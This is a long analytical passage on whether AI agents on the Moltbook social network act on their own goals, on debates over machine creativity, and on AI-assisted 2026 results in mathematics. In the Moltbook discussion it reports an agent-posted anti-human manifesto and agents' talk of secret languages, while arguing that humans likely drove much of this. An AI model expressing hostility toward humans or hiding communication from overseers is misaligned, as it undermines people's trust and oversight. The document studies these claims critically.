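Suppose an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, which average 4 hours. The squared differences from that average are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.4, and its square root is the standard deviation, about 0.63 hours. Dividing by the 4-hour average gives a CoV of about 0.16. A second agent has gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 0.3 and 14.5 hours. Its average is 5 hours and its standard deviation is about 5.79 hours, so its CoV is about 1.16. Li would call the first agent autonomous and the second human-influenced.

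| CoV | Li's reading | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These 9,838 agents were the only ones Li could classify. The other 82% had posted fewer than five times.

Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had spread widely. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion each began with an agent whose timing was irregular. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the unclear range, with a CoV of 0.88, but Li still attributed that theme to people because its share of posts fell sevenfold after the site shut down and restarted. The habit of writing about "my human" came from a suggestion in Moltbook's own instruction file that agents share something they had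 helped their human with. Li could not determine where the talk of secret languages came from.

This is a good reason not to cite the manifesto as evidence that AI agents had turned against humanity, but it is weaker evidence that a person wrote the manifesto, because a drop after the restart can have more than one cause. Posts about "my human" also became much rarer then, and Li attributed this to a disruption of the site's suggestions. Li also argued that the first consciousness post was too sophisticated, and the founding of Crustafarianism too deliberately absurd, to have come from an agent alone. Language models write both kinds of text easily, so judging by appearances can lead people to overlook a machine's work as well as to read too much into it.

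### What keeping to a timer shows

Li's study classes an agent as autonomous if it posts at regular intervals. A script that posted the temperature every four hours would pass this test with a CoV near zero, but nobody would say it had a will. An agent that used some judgement about when to post might fail. If it woke every four hours but found nothing worth posting at six wake-ups in a row, the gaps between its posts could be 4, 4, 28, 4 and 4 hours. That gives a CoV of about 1.09, so Li would class it as human-influenced.

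Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that very regular posting is a sign of automation but notes that irregular posting has many causes besides a human prompt. A mention by another agent may wake the agent early, a failed request may run again later, or the owner may shut the laptop. Lewis looked instead for speeds that no human could manage. For example, the agent eudaemon_0 once posted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a millisecond apart.

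The two methods can disagree about the same agent. Li traces the talk of consciousness to a post about error correction in several fields, apparently written by an agent called Dominus. Li's measure classifies the post's author as irregular, but Lewis found that on the same night Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment.

Irregular timing was also normal among the busiest accounts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of a forty-day study. The timing of 99 was irregular, yet the typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and for the most active agent it was about a hundredth of a second. An account with irregular timing can therefore be thoroughly automated. The study counted comments as well as posts, which Li did not, so its figures don't contradict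 Li's.

Fast posting rules out a person typing each comment, but a person may still be running the script that posts them. Li found that four accounts had written almost a third of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on a single day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person was running all four accounts.

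Li's main check on the timing measure used the shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline on 31 January after the security breach and came back on 3 February. Li calls this a gap of 44 hours, though the times in the study are about 68 hours apart. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li took this as a sign that agents run by humans had returned first. But elsewhere Li writes that agents on a heartbeat resumed before the human operators did.

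The restart had cancelled every agent's login, and a human had to log each one back in. Whichever agents returned first, the order shows how soon their owners noticed the outage, not which agents had been acting on their own. Li had no posts of known origin to test the timing measure on, and its results did not match the other signs of human influence in the study, such as promotional wording. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, borrows Li's idea but treats regular timing only as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior", which is the most that timing can support.

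An agent may also follow its owner's instructions closely without hearing from the owner between posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as programmable personas, because files written by people set out their beliefs, personality and rules for posting. One of the instruction files in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) stated that an agent had "FULL autonomy" and should not wait for human input. If that agent starts a conversation, it is following those instructions. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that agents' public posts cannot show how far the agents themselves decided what to post.

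### Shared norms and human-like crowds

Other studies found behaviour on Moltbook that looks more like a society. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. In 130 of the 189 larger communities (68.8%), they found recurring kinds of post, which they interpreted as shared norms. In February, agents flooded the site with posts in a fixed format for trading a token called mbc-20. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 305 of the 886 posts about the flood were complaints, some from communities it had not reached. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that upheld a norm.

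An agent's complaints about spam are weak evidence that it wants something. Online forums are full of such complaints, so a model trained on them would be likely to produce similar ones in the same situation. People may also have been steering some of the accounts that complained. The complaints would be better evidence of a want if the agents had also acted on them, for example by moving their discussions elsewhere.

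As a group, the agents also behaved in ways familiar from human social media. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. A few posts attracted huge discussions, while most attracted little attention. Much as on Twitter, the rate of new comments was roughly inversely proportional to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post received them at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. However, a discussion with twice as many comments had only about 1.7 times as many upvotes, compared with about twice as many on Reddit.

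Groups can show patterns like these whatever their members are like. For example, if a site displays new posts first, attention to old ones will fade whether the readers are people, agents with wills or simple scripts.

The studies also disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for changes in behaviour that came from sustained interaction and found no robust sign of them. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, agents moved towards the kinds of post that had earned them upvotes no more than chance would produce. Feng and colleagues, however, report that agents posted more after their most popular post.

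Both results could be right, since one concerns the content of agents' posts and the other concerns their number. But the result about quantity is easy to get by chance. Feng and colleagues measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. If the most popular post was the second of ten, the share would be 80% even if upvotes had no effect.

The most informative evidence comes from changes to Moltbook's instructions. Agents regularly fetched a checklist from the site and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared successive versions of the instruction files with what the agents did. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. The comparison had no control group, but it suggests that much of the upvoting came from the checklist rather than from agents' opinions of what they read.

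Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. This counts against calling Moltbook a society, but it doesn't show that the agents lacked a will, since plenty of people post online and never look at the replies.

### Goals that persist

People usually infer desires from long-standing patterns of behaviour, not single remarks. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of a colleague who routinely buys lottery tickets, so we assume they want to win. One manifesto, like one ticket purchase, doesn't establish such a pattern.

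Most agents on Moltbook did not show such a pattern. Feng and colleagues scored how closely agents' posts and comments matched the interests in their profiles. Among agents active for at least a week, the average score fell from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven. Pairing profiles with other agents' posts at random gave a typical score of 0.49. The profiles therefore seem to have had almost no influence on what the agents wrote about.

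The agent eudaemon_0 was more consistent, writing about trust between agents for days. It took up the term "isnad", the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars check a reported saying, from another agent and applied it to new problems, such as whether agents built on the same model can really confirm one another's claims. An account announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its "protocol", and eudaemon_0 denied this six minutes later. Lewis uses these episodes to argue, leaving consciousness aside, that an agent can describe its own set-up, draw conclusions from the description and act on them.

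But eudaemon_0's main job was to build a security tool for its owner, and an agent with that job in its files would probably keep returning to trust. In a stronger test, researchers would give the agent a different job, address it in another language and delete every line about trust from its files. If it still steered its work towards trust, neither the prompt nor the files could explain why, though its training might.

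### Goals that cost something

What someone will give up for a goal is better evidence that they have it than what they say about it. A person who says that rivers matter and spends every Saturday pulling tyres out of one is more convincing than a person who only says so. The agents on Moltbook gave up nothing by posting, because their owners paid for the computing.

Researchers could test an agent in a similar way. They might give it 100 calls to a language model for writing a report, and put a mistake in a reference work that it consults but has no instructions to maintain. Correcting the mistake would take 10 calls in one run and 60 in another. If the agent corrected the mistake when that took 10 calls but not when it took 60, and made similar trade-offs with other mistakes and other jobs, a goal of keeping the reference work accurate would explain its choices well.

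The agent gives something up by using calls only if it was trying to save them. The researchers would therefore need some runs without a mistake, to see whether the agent tries to save calls when it has no other use for them. They would also have to avoid mentioning mistakes in the instructions, because giving up calls when told to would show only that the agent follows instructions. Even then, the test would not show that giving up calls hurts the agent in the way that losing a Saturday can hurt a person.

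### Causes inside the model

An agent's behaviour can mislead an observer. A friend who avoids meat, for example, may only be pretending to care about animals. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Researchers can also change those representations and observe the effects.

One method starts with two sets of runs, in which an agent pursues a goal and in which it does not. At a chosen point in the network, the researchers average the internal activity over each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a candidate for the model's representation of the goal. They then run the agent on new tasks and subtract some multiple of v from its activity, h:

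h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. If v encodes the goal, the agent should stop pursuing it in many settings while still reading, planning and writing as well as before. If those abilities also get worse, the researchers have damaged the model. If nothing changes, something else was producing the behaviour. This experiment applies List's test for causal control to the network instead of the agent's files, and writing convincingly does not help an agent pass it.

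Ulisse Mini and colleagues did a simpler experiment of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a small network that steered a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Eleven of the network's channels tracked where the cheese was, and by altering them the researchers could partly redirect the mouse to a place they had chosen. Few people would say that this network has a will, since it could not choose whether to look for cheese. But the experiment shows that the network's representation of a goal helped steer the mouse, and none of the Moltbook studies provides comparable evidence about the agent that posted the manifesto.

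## Whether recombining learned material can produce a new idea

An agent could have goals of its own and still be unable to produce a new idea. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She accepted that it could work out numbers nobody had ever calculated, but thought people would always have to supply the method. The modern version of her objection is that a language model can only recombine the human writing it learned from.

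### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought Lovelace had judged fairly from the evidence she had, but that later machines need not share the Analytical Engine's limits. In response to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he asked how people could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what they had been taught.

Turing also remarked that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people expect not to be surprised because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. This reply is weaker, since a storm can also surprise people even though it has no ideas.

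His most interesting reply compares a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine could respond to ideas in the second way. If each idea leads to r further ideas on average, one idea leads to this many in total, counting itself:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1

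Suppose each idea prompts an average of r further ideas. If r is 0.8, one idea leads to a total of five, including itself, and the process dies out. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Turing thought most human minds were below this critical point. On this picture, a mind that never runs out of ideas differs only in degree from one that soon does.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a songwriter sets a lullaby to the rhythm of a goods train. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within the rules of a field, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules to allow ideas that the old ones excluded, as when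 Arnold Schoenberg gave up the rule that a piece of music has a home key.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that agents built on language models reach the first two kinds but not the third. A model chooses each action by predicting what is likely to come next, so it follows the rules that people already follow in that field. Some agents can write new tools for themselves, but the same model writes those tools. Franceschelli and Musolesi say agents can work between or beyond the examples they have seen, but cannot add a dimension that all the examples lack. Someone who knows only points on a sheet of paper could fill a gap or continue past the edge, but would need a third dimension to think of a point above the sheet.

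Few people dispute that AI can combine learned material in new ways. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory that, according to Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), nobody had thought to apply to it. Jeannot calls AI's capacity for larger shifts in science unproven, which is a more cautious claim than saying that agents cannot make them.

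The argument that a model cannot produce a text that changes the rules of a field has a gap, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the program excludes unlikely tokens, a model could in principle produce any text, though the chance may be negligible. If the tokens of a 100-token passage have a typical probability of 0.5, the model will produce it about 8 times in 10³¹ attempts. If training raises the typical probability to 0.9, the chance rises to about one in 38,000, which is a difference of degree.

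A valuable output produced by chance would not be creative unless something recognised its value, so a system also needs good judgement. Developers can train this judgement to some extent by rewarding successful answers. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that such training has pushed away from human patterns. They also say it may be impossible to design a proper test for transformational creativity, which makes it hard to know that agents lack it.

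Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, makes a similar distinction within mathematics. A system that recombines known moves can search for a kind of object that somebody has specified, such as a counterexample, but it cannot arrive at a new kind of object. Turing arrived at one in 1936 without being given a list of candidates to search. He turned the practice of a human clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object, now called a Turing machine.

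Gangloff calls the description of models as recombiners a conjecture and says that a single system that proposed a fruitful new category of object would refute the argument. Gangloff also grants that every new definition consists of existing elements. A group, a central object of modern algebra, is a set with an operation that meets a few conditions, and those conditions fit in a few lines of set theory. A search through all such definitions would eventually reach groups, even if nobody had named them. An unguided search would be hopeless, since 20 symbols can form about 10⁶⁵ strings of length 50. But a mathematician faces the same number of possibilities, and having a better sense of which ones are worth pursuing is again a difference of degree.

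### Einstein's jump from experience to axioms

Other critics start from physics. In a letter to Maurice Solovine, Albert Einstein drew a line for sense experience, E, with a system of axioms, A, above it. A curved line, the jump J, leads from E up to A. Scientists deduce particular statements from the axioms, which they check against experience. Einstein held that the axioms themselves can't be logically derived from experience.

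The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term "abduction" for reasoning that introduces new explanations. Suppose a bakery dusts all its loaves with flour. Someone who knows this, and knows that a loaf came from there, can deduce that it is floury. Someone who has bought many floury loaves there can infer the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and finds flour on the kitchen table might guess that a housemate has been to the bakery, which is abduction.

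Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack this third ability. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, as the test case. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General relativity needed new axioms, such as the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.
2. Induction could not supply them, because Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the data.
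3. Deduction could not supply them, because it has to start from axioms.
4. Einstein found them by abduction, which relied on imagining what a falling or accelerating person would feel.
5. Language models can perform induction and deduction but have no physical experience to draw on.
6. Language models therefore cannot make the jump.

The second premise has good support. The one known anomaly in Newton's theory was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, so a system that learned only by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. But Newton's theory also conflicted with the new theories of fields, and Zahavy allows that a model might detect this. He also thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

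The weakest point is the inference from the way Einstein found his axioms to the way anyone must find them. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. If the physicist lets go of an object at height h, the floor reaches it after a time t that depends on the acceleration a. On Earth, the object falls to the floor in a time that depends on the strength of gravity g:

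in the box: t = √(2h/a)

on Earth: t = √(2h/g)

If a equals g, the two times are equal whatever the object weighs. Anyone can see this match by comparing the formulas, without any bodily sensation. Einstein's new step was to treat the match as a principle rather than a coincidence. Having a body can't explain why he took that step, because other people had bodies too and didn't take it.

Zahavy's concessions weaken the premise further. He says that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the reasoning part of abduction. Language models now solve most puzzles of that type. He also says that in mathematics the material for a jump may be abstract formal systems, which can be explored without a body.

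In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) argues that a good diagram can serve the purpose that Zahavy assigns to physical experience. Farmer describes a model that was given a figure from gravitational-wave research, proposed that the mathematics behind the figure was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass, and then verified the equivalence. Farmer offers this episode only as a counterexample to the claim that all abduction needs a body, not as evidence that models are generally creative.

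Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one part of the jump, which is giving up a natural answer when the facts rule it out. In their simplest puzzle, the solver fills in a hidden set, and the natural answer is a set with one element. But the constraints require a set of at most three elements and an operation on it that changes something, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves one element alone. The only solution is a set of three elements in which the operation leaves one in place and swaps the other two.

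Fourteen models gave 13,300 answers under such constraints, and only one was the natural answer. Three of the models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and then solved 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models can abandon a default answer. But the researchers told them what was wrong with it, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which assumptions to drop.

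### Whether being wrong has to cost something

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reject Zahavy's premise about the body and put another in its place. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 was trying to explain the radiation of hot objects. Classical physics implied that such an object would radiate ever more energy at higher frequencies, without limit. Planck supposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of size

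E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. At high frequencies the packets are so large that the available heat can rarely supply one, which keeps the total finite. No bodily sensation led Planck to this idea.

Balani and Panda think he had the idea because the old theory's error was too burdensome to tolerate. They propose that a system can generate a new axiom only if larger errors use up more of its physical resources, such as energy. A language model with fixed weights uses as much energy on a wrong token as on a right one. They cite an experiment in which a model with 70 billion weights answered all the familiar questions correctly but only 17% of the hardest ones, while the average uncertainty in its token probabilities barely changed.

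The experiment shows that a model may not detect how unreliable it has become. It does not show that energy use produces new axioms, and Balani and Panda did not measure Planck's energy use. They point instead to hardships, namely his years of failed attempts and the professional isolation of Ludwig Boltzmann, whose methods he borrowed. Historians also doubt that the prediction of infinite energy motivated Planck, who already had a formula that fitted new measurements and wanted to derive it.

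Even if the premise were true, it would describe a design choice. When an AI agent writes a program that fails its tests, it must call the model again, so its mistakes already use extra energy. Balani and Panda themselves suggest hardware that would use more power for larger errors, though nobody has tested whether such hardware would improve abduction.

### Whether the argument rules out human novelty too

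Einstein also worked with other people's material. He took ideas about motion from Ernst Mach, the model of a field theory from James Clerk Maxwell, and the geometry of curved space from mathematicians, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. If "recombining" covers every way of making something out of what one has learned, then recombination can produce general relativity. General relativity took more than recombination if the word means only rearranging fixed pieces, but critics would then have to show that language models only rearrange fixed pieces, and they can't show this just by observing that a model draws on its training data.

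*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) holds that models have absorbed the patterns of human abduction, or forming hypotheses to explain evidence, from written examples and only appear to reason that way. Students also learn to form hypotheses from examples in books, and nobody concludes that they only appear to reason. The paper's stronger point is that people can test their guesses with experiments and debate. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone can't do that, but an agent with a laboratory or a program to run can.

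The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a truly new concept. He took learning a concept to mean guessing what a word applies to and checking the guess. Suppose a psychologist calls some cards "dax", and a volunteer works out that a dax is anything red or square. To make that guess, the volunteer must already have the concepts of red, square and "or", so they have only learned a new word for something they could already think. Nobody could learn a simple concept, one without parts, this way, because the guess would have to contain the concept itself. Fodor concluded that simple concepts are innate, and he thought most everyday concepts were simple.

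If Fodor was right, the limit applies to both people and machines. But few people accept that humans are born with the concept of a carburettor, so most critics look for a mistake in his account of learning.

### How a child acquires the concept of seven

The psychologist Susan Carey answered Fodor in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She argued that people can build a system of concepts that expresses more than the concepts they started with, and her main example is number. Infants have two relevant abilities, but neither lets them think of exactly seven. They can track up to about three objects exactly, and they can compare larger amounts roughly, telling 8 dots from 16 but not from 9.

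Carey's account of how children get there has four steps, and none of them looks closed to a machine:

| Step | What the child does | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns "one, two, three, four…" as a list without meaning, like a counting rhyme | Nothing unusual, since models learn sequences easily |
| 2 | Over many months, links "one", then "two", then "three" to sets of that size | Images or some other record of objects |
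| 3 | Notices that the next word goes with one more object | The ability to compare two patterns |
| 4 | Extends this to the whole list, so that "seven" means one more than six | A way to extend the pattern and keep the result |

Before the last step, a child who knows "two" will hand over two toy fish when asked for two, but a handful when asked for five. Afterwards, usually around three and a half or four, the child can count out any number on the list. In Carey's view, the list works as a placeholder. The child learns the order of the words first and their meanings later, so learning does not have to begin with a guess that already contains the new concept.

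Fodor's defenders object that the child needs the idea of "one more" to notice the pattern. The child does need it, but only for very small sets. The counting list then extends it to sizes that neither of the infant abilities could represent exactly. The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues raised a harder problem, which is that three or four examples do not determine how a pattern continues. The numbers might, for instance, start again after ten. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found in 2012 that many children who count out sets correctly do not yet know that adding one object means moving to the next word. The fourth step may therefore be slower and more piecemeal than Carey thought. These difficulties apply to any learner, not just to machines.

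Current systems differ from children only in that they don't keep the result, and stored notes or further training could let them keep it. This would be hard to demonstrate, because language models have already learned about numbers from human text. Researchers would have to train a model on text that contained the list of number words but no explanation of it.

The child doesn't invent number, though, because adults supply the list. In that respect, the child is more like a model learning from human text than like Planck, who had to write down his own placeholder. According to Balani and Panda, Planck at first treated his packets of energy as a formal device for getting the right law, and they gained a physical meaning later, partly through Einstein's work. A model can write down an equation before anyone knows what it means. It is harder to say whether a model can identify which equation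 deserves years of further work.

### Facts that appear only once in the training data

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) examines which features of training data help a model go beyond that data. It uses the Good-Turing method, which estimates how much a sample has missed. For example, if a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on her list is about 20%.

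Uzunoglu and colleagues call a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data a monofact. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed that if a model's probabilities match reality well, the share of monofacts in its training data sets a rough minimum for how often it states falsehoods. They assumed that nearly all unseen statements are false and that none looks more plausible than another, which rules out discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues added a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but does not confirm or rule out.

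Let μ be the share of monofacts, and suppose every statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. Let ρ be the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Leaving out allowances for sampling error and for badly matched probabilities, the theorem is:

α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ β × μ

If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, between 1% and 10% of the model's output should be discoveries. If each frontier statement has a one in ten chance of being true, the model will also produce about nine false ones for every discovery.

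To test this, the researchers trained two models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on data with shares of monofacts ranging from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. In one task, the models had to name a material with given properties. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the correct answers were formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the other task, the models had to find the one change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. Each model first trained on 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA examples, then on 4,000 more that included written reasoning.

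In both tasks and for both models, discoveries rose steadily with the share of monofacts, whether the model had one attempt or sixteen. More reasoning produced more discoveries but did not change the trend. Discoveries still rose with the share of combinations that appeared once when every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements, so variety in the training data did not explain the trend. The trend disappeared when the researchers repeated the second stage of training three or five times on the same data, which made the models' probabilities less accurate.

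The experiments match the theorem only loosely. The theorem is about individual statements, while the materials task treats each combination of elements as one fact, so water and hydrogen peroxide would count as two appearances of the same fact. α and β are also hard to measure in a real science, so the formula cannot predict how many discoveries a particular model will make.

Still, the models gave correct answers that were not in their training data, so learning from examples does not limit a model to repeating them. How far they could extrapolate depended on having seen relevant examples. Models trained only on the DNA task found far fewer materials, and for them the share of monofacts made no difference. Every answer was a chemical formula or a change to a DNA sequence, as the task required, so this was exploratory creativity in Boden's sense. A similar test of transformational creativity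 would have to score answers whose form nobody had specified in advance, and comparing them with database entries would not be enough.

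## New results and new theories in mathematics and science

In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Unlike a correct chemical formula, a proof can contain new concepts. Some of these proofs also have a record of who chose the problem, supplied the method, introduced any new concept and judged the result worthwhile.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who produced it |
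|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down under a smooth outside force | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems, in 722 manuscripts | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 20 November | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude |
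| 4 December | The four-dimensional sphere has "exotic" versions | An unreleased OpenAI model |

### The equations of fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, the main one is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction), and f any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth it out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the question on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

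A speed can become infinite in a finite time if it doubles at an ever faster rate. Suppose a vortex takes an hour to double its speed, and each further doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before. All the doublings, however many there are, then fit into 80 minutes:

60 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 60 × 4/3 = 80

According to Scientific American, most experts left the force f out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow could break down. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force might matter. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, outlined their approach in a post on Mastodon. They start with a flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the flow. When the ripple has grown strong enough to dominate, they add a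 still finer one and repeat the process.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, spent about a year extending this approach with the help of language models. In August they proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. Two other mathematicians had supplied the approach, Alpöge and Buckmaster chose to pursue it, and the models helped them complete it.

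OpenAI started its own attempt on 1 September, after its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what they did:

1. They gave the open Clay problems and some others to groups of agents. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a breakdown.
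2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, showed that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force.
3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's Codex software to pick out each group's best insights, and passed these on to other groups.
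5. A group of about 10,000 agents found a breakdown some 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite. It is easy to invent a flow that reaches infinite speed and then calculate the force it needs, by rearranging the equation:

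f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

But the calculated force usually becomes infinite too, and the official problem requires a smooth one. In the agents' vortex, the terms on the right-hand side grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Buckmaster has questioned how OpenAI arrived at the same unusual approach so soon after word of the pair's work spread. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) describes this as an accusation of copying. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

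Whoever is right, the agents did not come up with the idea that the force might be the weak point. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published it, the agents could search a stored copy of the internet, and the official problem includes versions with a force. The precise cancellation seems to be the agents' work, although people repeatedly told them where to look. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits OpenAI's mathematicians with the result and describes the agents as working under their direction.

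In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force. The models did much of the work, but Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the routes experts already expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats itself on ever smaller scales. For example, the flow might look the same each time it has shrunk by half and doubled its speed. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

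### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, that begins as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to values of s for which the sum that defines it has no finite value, including complex numbers. Riemann hypothesized that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number is close to a standard estimate. Below a trillion, for example, the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million. The true count is about 37.6 billion, and the actual error is 38,263.

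In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude improved a long-standing result on the minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and two groups of specialists confirmed it the next day.

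thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He set out to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to a setting where they might apply to the real problem. He wrote that Claude then began to outpace him.

His example starts from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a related question about counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, many times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then:

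N ≤ D ÷ m

So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a 50-fold zero at each solution, there are at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians can detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so it was hard to see how the method could apply to primes.

Work on the simplified problem led to the idea of imitating the repeats with a chain of "theta lifts", a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, so a count up to a million would take 1,000 lifts. Alpöge wrote that there had been tens of such moments.

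This account is better evidence of a machine's own contribution than a list of solved problems. Alpöge chose the approach, but International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. If so, he can't have supplied every later step. However, the account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, and nobody else has published a record of the sessions.

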